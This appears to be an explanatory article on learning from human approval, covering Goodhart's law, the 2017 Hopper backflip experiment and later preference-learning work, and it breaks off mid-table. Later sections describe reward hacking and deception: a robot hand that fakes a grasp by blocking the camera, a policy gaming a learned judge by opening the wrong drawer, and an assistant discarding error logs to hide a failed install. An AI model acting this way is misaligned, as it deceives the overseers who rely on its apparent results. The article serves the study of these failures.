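# Human approval as a training signal for vague tasks, and how optimising it can miss the goal

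## What is approval-based training, and what is Goodhart's law?

Approval-based training teaches a computer system a task using people's recorded responses to what the system does. Programmers use it for vague tasks, meaning those whose success people can recognise more easily than they can define. A backflip is the standard example. Almost anyone can tell a good one from a bad one, but a definition exact enough for a computer would have to state how high, how fast and how straight the body should go, and what counts as a landing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced an early success with the method, described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Recommending a film and writing a helpful answer to a question are vague in the same way.

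### Why programmers ask for judgements

The usual way to train a system to act is reinforcement learning. A program, which the field calls an agent, acts in a real or simulated environment. At every step it takes in an observation, such as the joint angles of a robot, and puts out an action, such as how hard to drive each motor. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. The program also receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. (Designers usually discount later rewards, so that a reward counts for a little less the longer it takes to arrive.)

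What a system learns then depends on where its reward comes from. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Scrambling an egg and cleaning a table, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), have no score, so a programmer would have to compute one from the robot's sensors. A rough attempt tends to reward something close to the task instead of the task itself. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which designers wanted a red Lego brick on top of a blue one and based the reward on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The trained policy flipped the red brick over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. A fuller score would also have required the red brick to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, but a designer can easily leave out one such condition.

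Recorded demonstrations sometimes avoid the problem, because a system can learn to copy them. They do not help when nobody can perform the task, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, an example Christiano and colleagues mention. People can still judge what such a robot does. Judging can also be quicker than writing a scoring formula. OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing one for a backflip, and it produced a less elegant flip than under an hour of human judgements did.

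The observer is the person whose judgement or behaviour supplies the training signal, and may be a paid rater, a user or a viewer. An observer can pick the better of two attempts, score a single attempt with a number, or give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Comparisons also avoid the problem of raters using a scale differently. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen attempt was.

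Designers can also infer approval from behaviour, such as clicking a link, buying a product or watching a film to the end. This implicit approval takes almost no effort to collect. But a person who clicks hasn't said whether the item was good, so the designer has to assume an answer.

### Three quantities and two gaps

Christiano and colleagues worked with reinforcement learning systems that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Human judgement is slow, and paying someone to score all of that experience would be prohibitively expensive, so they collected judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and fitted a model to predict the rest. Such a model, now called a reward model, takes in a behaviour and estimates how much an observer would approve of it. The policy then trains on these estimates. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or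 RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarisation, question-answering and general assistance among the language-model tasks for which developers have used it.

Three quantities are now in play, and they are easy to run together:

- the goal, G: how far a behaviour does what the people who set the task want done;
- approval, A: how favourably the observer responds to the behaviour, or would respond on seeing it;
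- predicted approval, P: the reward model's estimate of A.

Training pushes up P, while the people who set the task care about G. The distance between them has two parts:

P − G = (P − A) + (A − G)

Training can go wrong because people approve of bad results or because the reward model mispredicts what they would approve of, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a simulated gymnast stumbles when landing a flip, but the camera angle hides the stumble. The observer approves, and the reward model correctly predicts that approval, even though the flip was bad. Now suppose training produces a twitching motion unlike anything in the clips that people judged. An observer would reject it at a glance, but the reward model may score it highly because it was not trained on similar examples.

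Krakovna and colleagues identify both problems, misleading feedback and a reward model that generalises poorly. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction when they state the limits of their work. Their experiments measure the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people intend.

The two gaps need different remedies. More judgements from the same observer will usually bring the reward model's predictions closer to the observer's approval, but they won't correct for a stumble hidden from the observer. A more accurate reward model will just reproduce the observer's mistake more faithfully. A service that ranks films by their average rating uses no reward model, so it has no prediction error, but it can still recommend films that people rate highly and get little from.

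### Goodhart's law

Approval and predicted approval are both proxies, which are measurable quantities that a system optimises in place of the goal. Goodhart's law, the best-known saying about proxies, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

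The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. He described "Goodhart's Law" as the idea that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account that a blog reposted in 2018, he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Hoskin (1996) put it more concisely in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, and most people now quote her version.

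The English National Health Service, for example, set a target meant to improve access to family doctors. The BMJ article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* cites a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice would not let them book three or more working days ahead. A practice that refuses advance bookings records only short waits, even if some patients would have found a later appointment more convenient.

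### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The adage does not explain why the measure stops being a good one. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the adage covers at least four mechanisms. They use the term "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. For example, this week's top-rated film is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in who rated it.

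In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a range where nobody has checked the relationship between the measure and the goal. People comparing ordinary answers may have good reason to prefer the longer one. A policy trained on that preference can end up writing answers far longer than any they judged, past the point where more text helps. Gao and colleagues use this example and report seeing policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The fitted relationship may have been too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to a nearly straight part of a curve, or the world may behave differently at the extreme.

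Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Viewers tend to finish films they enjoy, but a service that hides the stop button will get more films finished without increasing enjoyment. Similarly, if informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and padding then raises the score without adding information. Overlong answers can therefore come from either mechanism. Stopping training sooner can help where length is useful up to a point, but padding was never useful and needs a different remedy.

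Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, such as a distributor who buys five-star ratings for a film. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it becomes to corruption. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the Goodhart after whom the law is named, models a predictor that is trained on data nobody has manipulated and then applied to people who alter their own details, at some cost, to get a better result. In approval-based training, the second party could also be the policy. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models could.

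The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match what earlier writers discussed. Also, in the simplest regressional case, optimising a proxy gives less improvement than the proxy suggests but does no harm.

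### How much of the top score is luck?

The regressional case is simple enough to work through. Let approval equal the goal plus an error:

A = G + e

Suppose that G and e are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve) with the same variance, and that the error e averages zero. If an option's approval is 30 points above average, that lead is the sum of a contribution from G and a contribution from e. Because G and e vary equally, on average 15 of the points come from G and the other 15 are error.

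For unequal variances, Gao and colleagues give a general formula. Applied to goal and approval, with μ for the average score, it reads:

expected G, given A = μ + (A − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction rises to four fifths, and error accounts for the remaining fifth of the lead.

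A longer list of options makes the luck larger in absolute terms. Suppose that goal scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the error also has a standard deviation of 10. The standard results for the largest of several normal draws then give these averages:

| Number of options | Approval of the most approved option | Goal score of that option | Goal score of the truly best option |
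|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 82.4 |

The winner's approval score exceeds its goal score by about 11 points in the first row and about 23 in the last. The winner's goal score still rises down the table, and someone who can see only approval can do no better than pick the option with the highest approval. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here that means halving every lead, which corrects the predicted goal scores but doesn't change the ranking.

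That reassurance depends on the assumptions. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice in which the size of the error differs between options. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will belong to one of the bad five about nine times in ten. Similarly, behaviour that observers judge erratically will be overrepresented at the top of an approval ranking, even if their errors average out to zero. Independence is also a strong assumption, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) offers a formal account that doesn't require it.

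When the assumptions do hold, expected success at the goal always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw success rise and then fall in their experiments as optimisation continued, so simple noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism.

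## How did human approval teach a simulated robot to do a backflip?

The robot that learned the backflip, Hopper, is a single leg with four parts and three joints that moves in two dimensions in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. At each time step, the policy receives eleven numbers describing the robot's height, angles and speeds, and outputs a torque (turning force) for each joint. Researchers normally use Hopper to test whether a program can learn to hop forwards. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted backflips instead, but gave the program no score for doing them. Its only information about the goal came from a person choosing between short video clips.

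### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. In the first, the policy controls the robot in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. The second cuts clips from the recorded motion and shows them to the observer in pairs. The third fits the reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, to all the choices the observer has made so far. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) point out in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that this design separates learning the goal from learning how to achieve it. Because the reward changes while the policy is learning, the team chose a type of learning algorithm that copes well with such changes.

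The clips last one to two seconds (1.5 seconds in the robot experiments). The observer can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. The two clips usually begin from different positions, so an observer may have to compare a robot in mid-air with one lying on the ground.

Observers needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clip length at which that proportion held. Single frames did much worse, and would have required many more comparisons to match the results from clips.

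A person can judge only a tiny share of the motion, so it matters which pairs the software shows. The team trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. The models therefore tend to agree where the observer's past choices make the preference clear and to differ where they don't. For every pair it showed, the software drew about ten candidates, had each model predict the observer's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If all three models already rank a small hop above lying still, the observer's answer adds little information. The models may disagree about a clumsy backward tumble and a clean vertical jump, so an answer about that pair is more useful. The policy trained on the average of the three models' scores.

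Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and they found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. The timing of the comparisons mattered more. The team collected a quarter of them at the start, from a policy that moved at random, and the rest at a decreasing rate during training. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward models captured only part of the task, and in the video game Pong some policies learned to rally endlessly rather than score.

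### How does a choice between clips become a reward?

The observer says only which clip is better, but the policy needs a number at every time step. The link between them is a formula for the chance that the observer will prefer the first clip:

Pr(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the time steps of the first clip, and R₂ is the same sum for the second. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

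Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula then gives a predicted probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, that the observer prefers the first clip. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference between the sums matters. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point for the reward, and the team rescaled the predictions to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

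People also sometimes press the wrong key, at much the same rate however obvious the answer is. The formula alone doesn't account for this, because under it the chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%.

To fit the reward model, the training software minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the observer actually chose:

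loss = −Σ [μ₁ log Pr(first preferred) + μ₂ log Pr(second preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the observer chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the observer chose the second, the values swap, and for a tie both are one half. In the example, with the allowance for random answers, choosing the first clip adds 0.35 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.23. The allowance matters most when the clips' sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, a mistaken choice adds 10 to the loss under the plain formula but only about 3 with the allowance, which limits how much one mistake can distort the model.

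Observers choose between whole clips, without marking which moments made a clip good. Each clip lasts 1.5 seconds and contains between 15 and 60 time steps, depending on the robot. The reward model is trained to score single steps so that the sums of those scores account for hundreds of choices between clips. If observers keep choosing clips with backward rotation, steps with backward rotation end up with high scores. The policy then gets useful feedback long before it can complete a flip, because even a slight backward lean in the air scores a little higher than standing still.

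The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the value of its moments, with each moment counting equally and none depending on what came before. This is close enough for a single backflip.

### The learned flip and the hand-written one

After 900 comparisons, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another. Christiano and colleagues needed less than an hour of human time, or under four seconds per comparison. OpenAI reports that the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time. With the same settings and 800 comparisons, the team also taught Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to move forwards on one leg.

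For comparison, OpenAI published the reward function that had taken its researchers two hours to write. In words, it reads:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor drive + 0.05 × backward speed)

- Backward spin is the speed at which the robot's body rotates backwards. It multiplies everything else, so a robot that isn't rotating earns nothing, and one that rotates forwards normally loses points.
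- Height is the height of the body, which makes rotation in the air worth more than rotation near the ground.
- Motor drive multiplies the command to each joint by the speed at which that joint is turning, and adds up the three results. It is high when the motors push hard in the direction in which the joints are already moving.
- Backward speed is how fast the robot travels backwards.

OpenAI judged this function's flip the less elegant of the two, probably because the formula has no term for landing upright, a straight body or a clean take-off. A landing raises the reward only indirectly, since a robot that has crashed can't easily start rotating again.

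In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) trained Hopper in three ways. They scored the best run of each with the function that had taken two hours to write by hand, and counted the flips in eight seconds by eye. A policy trained directly on the function scored 19,860 and did two flips. Their own method, in which people rate how closely the robot's movement matches a video, also led to two flips but scored 3,365. The 2017 method scored 2,064 and led to one flip.

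This isn't quite a fair test of the 2017 method, because Gandhi and colleagues gave it 350 comparisons instead of 900 and were evaluating a rival to it. The more useful finding is that the hand-written function is a weak proxy for a good backflip. Two policies that did the same number of flips differed almost sixfold in score, so a high score mostly reflects something other than the number of flips, such as how fast or how high the robot spins.

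### What happened on tasks with a known score?

A backflip has no official score, so researchers can't use it to measure how accurately the reward model captures an observer's intention. Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight standard robot tasks that do have a score, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole. They hid the score from the program during training and used it only to measure the result. With 700 labels (answered comparisons), the method nearly matched, on all eight tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning with full access to the score, although training was less stable.

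The team also replaced the human observer with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. With 1,400 of these artificial labels, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true score. The team tentatively suggests that the learned reward is higher for movements that usually lead to success, which provides guidance earlier. Real people's labels ranged from half as useful as the artificial ones to equally useful. But on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

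Those instructions limit what the benchmark results can show about vague tasks. Most of the human labels came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm but followed rules for judging the clips. For Hopper's usual task, the rule was to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right and, if the clips are roughly tied, the one in which the centre is higher. Such a rule nearly defines success, so the results show that the method can recover a known score from comparisons. They are weaker evidence of what happens when observers have only their own sense of what looks right, as they do with a backflip. The human results also come from a single run per task.

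### Why the backflip worked

The backflip is a success. The robot does what the people who set the task wanted, and it does so repeatedly.

Much of this is due to the task. A flip is short, so a clip of a second or two shows a recognisable part of it. Hopper moves in a flat plane and the camera views it from the side, so its limbs don't block each other from view and a bad movement can't look good because observers misjudge depth. (Depth did mislead observers in another OpenAI test, where a robot hand had to grasp an object.) People also agree closely on what a backflip looks like, and the goal is almost entirely a matter of appearance, because the flip had no further purpose. Approval therefore nearly matches the goal, and because people kept comparing clips during training, predicted approval had little chance to diverge from actual approval.

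The method does worse where these conditions fail. In the video game Q*bert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to judge.

One weakness in the evidence for the backflip is that the authors both gave the feedback and judged the result, whereas contractors labelled the benchmark tasks. The authors acknowledge that, without a score, they can only assess the behaviour by eye and present the videos. The lack of an independent measure of success matters less here than it would in a study of medical advice, because anyone can watch the published videos and recognise a backflip. But the experiment can't show whether a stranger's approval would have taught the robot equally well.

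A more basic limit is that observers can judge only what they can see. The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract points for large torques, which discourages a robot from straining its motors. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't directly see torques. That was a reasonable choice for an experiment on learning from human preferences, but it also meant that observers' approval could not reflect strain. A smooth flip would get the same label as an equally smooth one that overloaded every joint.

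The reward model received the torques among its inputs, so it could have learned to penalise strain, but nothing in its training taught it to because no label depended on them. The hand-written function was no better, since its motor-drive term gives extra reward for pushing hard. Strain does no harm to a simulated leg, but a physical robot would use more energy and its parts would wear faster, and neither effect appears in a video.

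### Fewer labels, harder flips

Later researchers adopted Hopper's backflip as an informal test, and the number of comparisons needed fell quickly. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught the flip with 50 comparisons. Before collecting any comparisons, their program explores, with a reward for reaching positions unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied movements instead of aimless twitching. It also keeps all its past experience and rescores it each time the reward model changes, whereas the 2017 method had to keep collecting new experience.

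Lee and colleagues also found a case in which human judgement made up for a flaw in a benchmark's official score. Walker, a simulated robot with two legs, can earn the maximum score for walking while using only one of them. People used 200 comparisons to teach it to walk on both. A benchmark's official score is itself a proxy that somebody wrote, and the people watching could see that this one was incomplete.

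A double backflip, with two rotations in one jump, puts pressure on the assumption that a clip is the sum of its moments. Halfway through the first rotation and halfway through the second, the robot can be in much the same posture and turning at much the same speed. A reward model that looks at one moment at a time has trouble telling them apart, and so can't easily express a preference for exactly two rotations. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the model in two ways. Their reward for each moment depends on everything that has happened so far in the clip, and each moment also has a weight, so that a few decisive instants can count for more than the rest:

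R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on its own moment, this reduces to the 2017 formula. Hopper learned the double backflip with the new model and 300 comparisons, collected in three rounds of 100. It did not learn the move with a reward model that based each reward on a single moment.

A more recent result makes it less clear that the change was necessary. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, taught Hopper a double backflip in 34 minutes with networks the same size as the 2017 ones. If the newer networks also scored single moments, the earlier failure may have had more to do with the number or choice of labels than with that way of scoring.

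Kompatscher and colleagues changed how people give their judgements. Their software groups all the recorded movements by similarity and displays them on a circular chart. The user picks two groups, watches them side by side and says which comes closer to the intended movement. The software turns each answer into as many paired preferences as the larger group has members. The double backflip took 1,032 preferences but far fewer human judgements, so the figure isn't comparable with the 900 from 2017.

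Giving users a choice of what to compare also helps early in training, when the easiest comparisons are between a robot that has fallen over and one that is still standing. The authors warn that a user who answers only those will teach the robot to stand still. A user who can see the whole range of movements can also tell the program that crawling forwards is better than lying down. In simulated trials on six tasks, final scores were 69% higher on average when an artificial user explored and compared groups instead of the usual pairs.

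All these later flips share the same weakness in their evidence, because Lee and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Kompatscher and colleagues each supplied the feedback for their own flips. Kim and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that robot tasks need expert judges and that answers from crowd workers can be noisy. In their written instructions for Hopper's ordinary task, however, they told labellers to favour movement that uses little energy, which is too much to ask even of experts who have only a video to go by.

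### Can a program stand in for the observer?

Judging clips takes people a lot of time, so researchers often have a program do it instead. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), Liu, Datta and colleagues taught Hopper a backflip with no human observer. A program compared the clips by scoring them with OpenAI's hand-written function. It made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close to call. Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that their method can teach behaviours for which a reward is hard to write by hand, but every label in this experiment came from a hand-written reward. The experiment shows that the method can learn efficiently from comparisons, but it did not test how well the method learns from human ones.

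Kim and colleagues had people and a scripted labeller judge the same pairs of clips, and the two often disagreed. In one pair, the script chose a four-legged robot that was nearer its destination, although the robot had flipped over and was stuck. The human labeller chose the one still on its feet. On their hopping and walking tasks, a reward model based on single moments led to an average score of 80 with the script's labels and 62 with people's. Tests with scripted labels can therefore make a method look more reliable than it will be in use.

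A language model can also write the reward function, which saves the two hours of work, but the task remains difficult. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes code that a language model produced for Hopper's backflip without any feedback. The main term rewards the speed at which the foot joint turns, in either direction. A robot could earn this reward by waggling its foot, or by flipping forward instead of backward. Another term rewards forward travel and penalises backward travel ten times as heavily. Training on this code may still produce a flip, but the code specifies one less clearly than OpenAI's function does and doesn't describe how a flip should look.

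Human choices can fix some of this. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model proposes reward functions, and feedback on the resulting movements guides its next attempts. One task was to make a simulated human figure jump. When the figure was judged only by its distance from the ground, it often learned to raise one leg and then lower it to stay in the air longer, and later rounds improved little on this. When a volunteer judged the whole movement instead, the figure learned to bend its legs and lower its body before taking off. Shown two videos in random order, 17 of 20 participants preferred the figure trained with human choices. That vote is closer to an outside check than anything in the 2017 backflip experiment, although it still measures approval.

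A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images as well as text, is a more natural substitute for the observer, because it can judge the clips themselves. It could notice the overturned robot that the script missed. It would also add a step to the chain from the goal to the reward. If J is the verdict of the artificial judge, the gap from the previous section becomes:

P − G = (P − J) + (J − A) + (A − G)

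The new middle term is the error from using the judge in place of a person. Researchers can measure it the way Kim and colleagues tested their script, by giving people and the judge the same pairs and counting disagreements. The last term stays the same, because a judge given the same video as a person gets no more information about the torques. If it learned to imitate people's choices perfectly, it would approve the same strained flip.

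## How can a robot win approval without doing the task?

OpenAI's post announcing the backflip also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The trained policy moved the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to grasp the object.

The public evidence for this case is an animation and a brief description. OpenAI doesn't report how often the policy made this movement, how many observers it misled or how long they took to notice. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

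The observers approved of behaviour that did not achieve the goal, so neither a better reward model nor more comparisons from the same camera would have fixed the problem. The white lines helped because they changed what the observers could see.

This problem is generally called partial observation, meaning that the observer sees only part of what determines whether the goal was met. It can occur without a camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions a 2024 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a simulated overseer didn't know whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost.

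### Trial and error is enough

Training can produce this movement without a plan, though OpenAI's statement that such policies "trick the evaluators" may suggest one. Early on, the hand moves more or less at random, and some of its movements put it in front of the object. If observers choose clips of those movements, training makes them more frequent. The policy never needs information about the camera or the observer.

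*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical theory of such failures. It uses a philosophical definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, so the robot hand can meet it through trial and error alone.

Training would favour this movement, or feint, if it earned more approval on average than an honest attempt to grasp the object. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time and a visible failure earns 0. Observers can't judge depth well, so they give 0.8 to anything that looks like a grasp. The feint always looks like a grasp and earns 0.8, while an honest attempt looks like one only when it succeeds, so it averages 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With depth cues, observers recognise most feints and give them 0.1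 on average. A real grasp now earns 1, so an honest attempt averages 0.5.

| | Feint | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval without depth cues | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average approval with depth cues | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of attempts that grasp the object | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the depth cues, the feint earns more approval on average than an honest attempt, unless honest attempts never fail. With them, an honest attempt earns more as soon as it succeeds more than one time in ten. A robot early in training may well succeed less often than that, so the feint can still earn more approval even with a good depth cue.

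### A case with measured rates

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of the kind the 2017 case lacks, although a learned model judged the robot instead of a person. The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge, Robometer, scores a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. Before training against Robometer, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%.

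Robometer training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the team instead rewarded the policy using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The team then tested the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm. Successes rose from 10.8% of trials before Robometer training to 17.5% after it, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%, which someone tracking only the success rate would have missed.

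Robometer also looked accurate overall. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, that figure fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to score low.

The explanation also applies to the hand. Under this kind of training, a behaviour becomes more common if it scores better than the one it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer didn't have to score better than opening the right one, because it could replace the many attempts that achieved nothing. Likewise, a feigned grasp doesn't have to look better than a real one while most other attempts are fumbles.

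The cause is different, however, because a person watching the same images could presumably have seen which drawer opened. The error is mostly a mismatch between the artificial judge and a human one. The repair still resembles the white lines. Luo and colleagues redrew the images so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its starting position, and opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on scores from the redrawn images raised success by 14.1 points, but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points.

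### What the observer thinks happened

The theory of Lang and colleagues starts from what the observer believes after watching a clip. The observer gives a probability to each thing that might have happened. In the invented example, an observer sees what looks like a grasp and is 80% sure it is real. If a real grasp is worth 1 and a feint 0, the observer values the clip at 0.8.

Let G be the true return of a run, meaning the total reward that the observer would give it with full information. The return as it looks to the observer is then:

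G_obs = the sum, over everything that might have happened, of (probability the observer gives it) × (its true return)

G_obs corresponds to what earlier sections called approval. Averaging both quantities over all the runs that a policy produces gives J, how good the policy is, and J_obs, how good it looks. Each run also has two errors, at least one of which is always zero:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

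underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

For the hand without depth cues, the averages are:

| | Feint | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| True value, J | 0 | 0.5 |
| Apparent value, J_obs | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average overestimation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average underestimation | 0 | 0.1 |

The honest attempt has some underestimation because the doubtful observer gives each real grasp 0.8 instead of 1.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference, which is normally the truly best policy:

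- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and it is worse.

A robot that wins approval by pretending to do the task is engaging in deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

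### Why one of the two must occur

The central theorem makes several assumptions. What happened fully determines what the observers see, with no random noise. Observers choose between clips by the usual preference formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. The number of comparisons is unlimited, and the software treats the observers as if they saw everything. Under these conditions, RLHF favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs. By the theorem, if this policy isn't truly the best and the truly best one doesn't look best, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy.

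The proof rests on one identity, which follows from the definitions:

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Switching from the honest attempt to the feint raises J_obs by 0.4 and lowers J by 0.5, so the right-hand side grows by 0.9. The left-hand side must grow by the same amount, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Here overestimation rises by 0.8 and underestimation falls by 0.1. In general, deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with a better appearance, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with a worse result.

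The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it doesn't show how often training will go wrong or how badly. The definitions also cover more than their names suggest. By the numbers above, the feint counts as overjustification too, because it is worse than the honest attempt and nobody can underestimate a worthless grasp, even though the feint doesn't justify anything. Overestimation isn't always a fault, either. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which people overestimate the best available action, and another in which they underestimate a poor one.

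They acknowledge that real people don't choose as the formula assumes, but call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. One of their examples supports this without using the formula. As with the hand, the best action sometimes fails visibly, while a worse one always looks the same as success. If observers favour that appearance, training selects the worse action because it produces it every time. If they disfavour it, training selects visible failure. As long as observers have only this view, no feedback they give leads to the best action.

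The theory covers facts that observers can't see when they judge. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from misprediction, in which people misjudge how an interaction will affect them later. A better camera angle helps observers spot a robot that is only pretending to do the task, but it doesn't help them predict whether they will be glad of the result next month.

### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software while the observer reads only the log. In one example, the assistant installs a graphics card driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more.

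After installing the driver, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it while discarding error messages. The log records a successful CUDA installation with either method. But if the log mentions only the driver, the observer can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation.

Suppose the installation works half the time and the observer thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the observer values a silent log at the average, −2. An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Discarding the error message therefore makes a failure look 2 points better to the observer while making it 1 point worse.

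The table gives the average true and apparent returns for this case and for one in which installation rarely works and the observer is very suspicious.

| Action after installing the driver | True (works 50%) | Apparent (suspicion 50%) | True (works 10%) | Apparent (suspicion 90%) |
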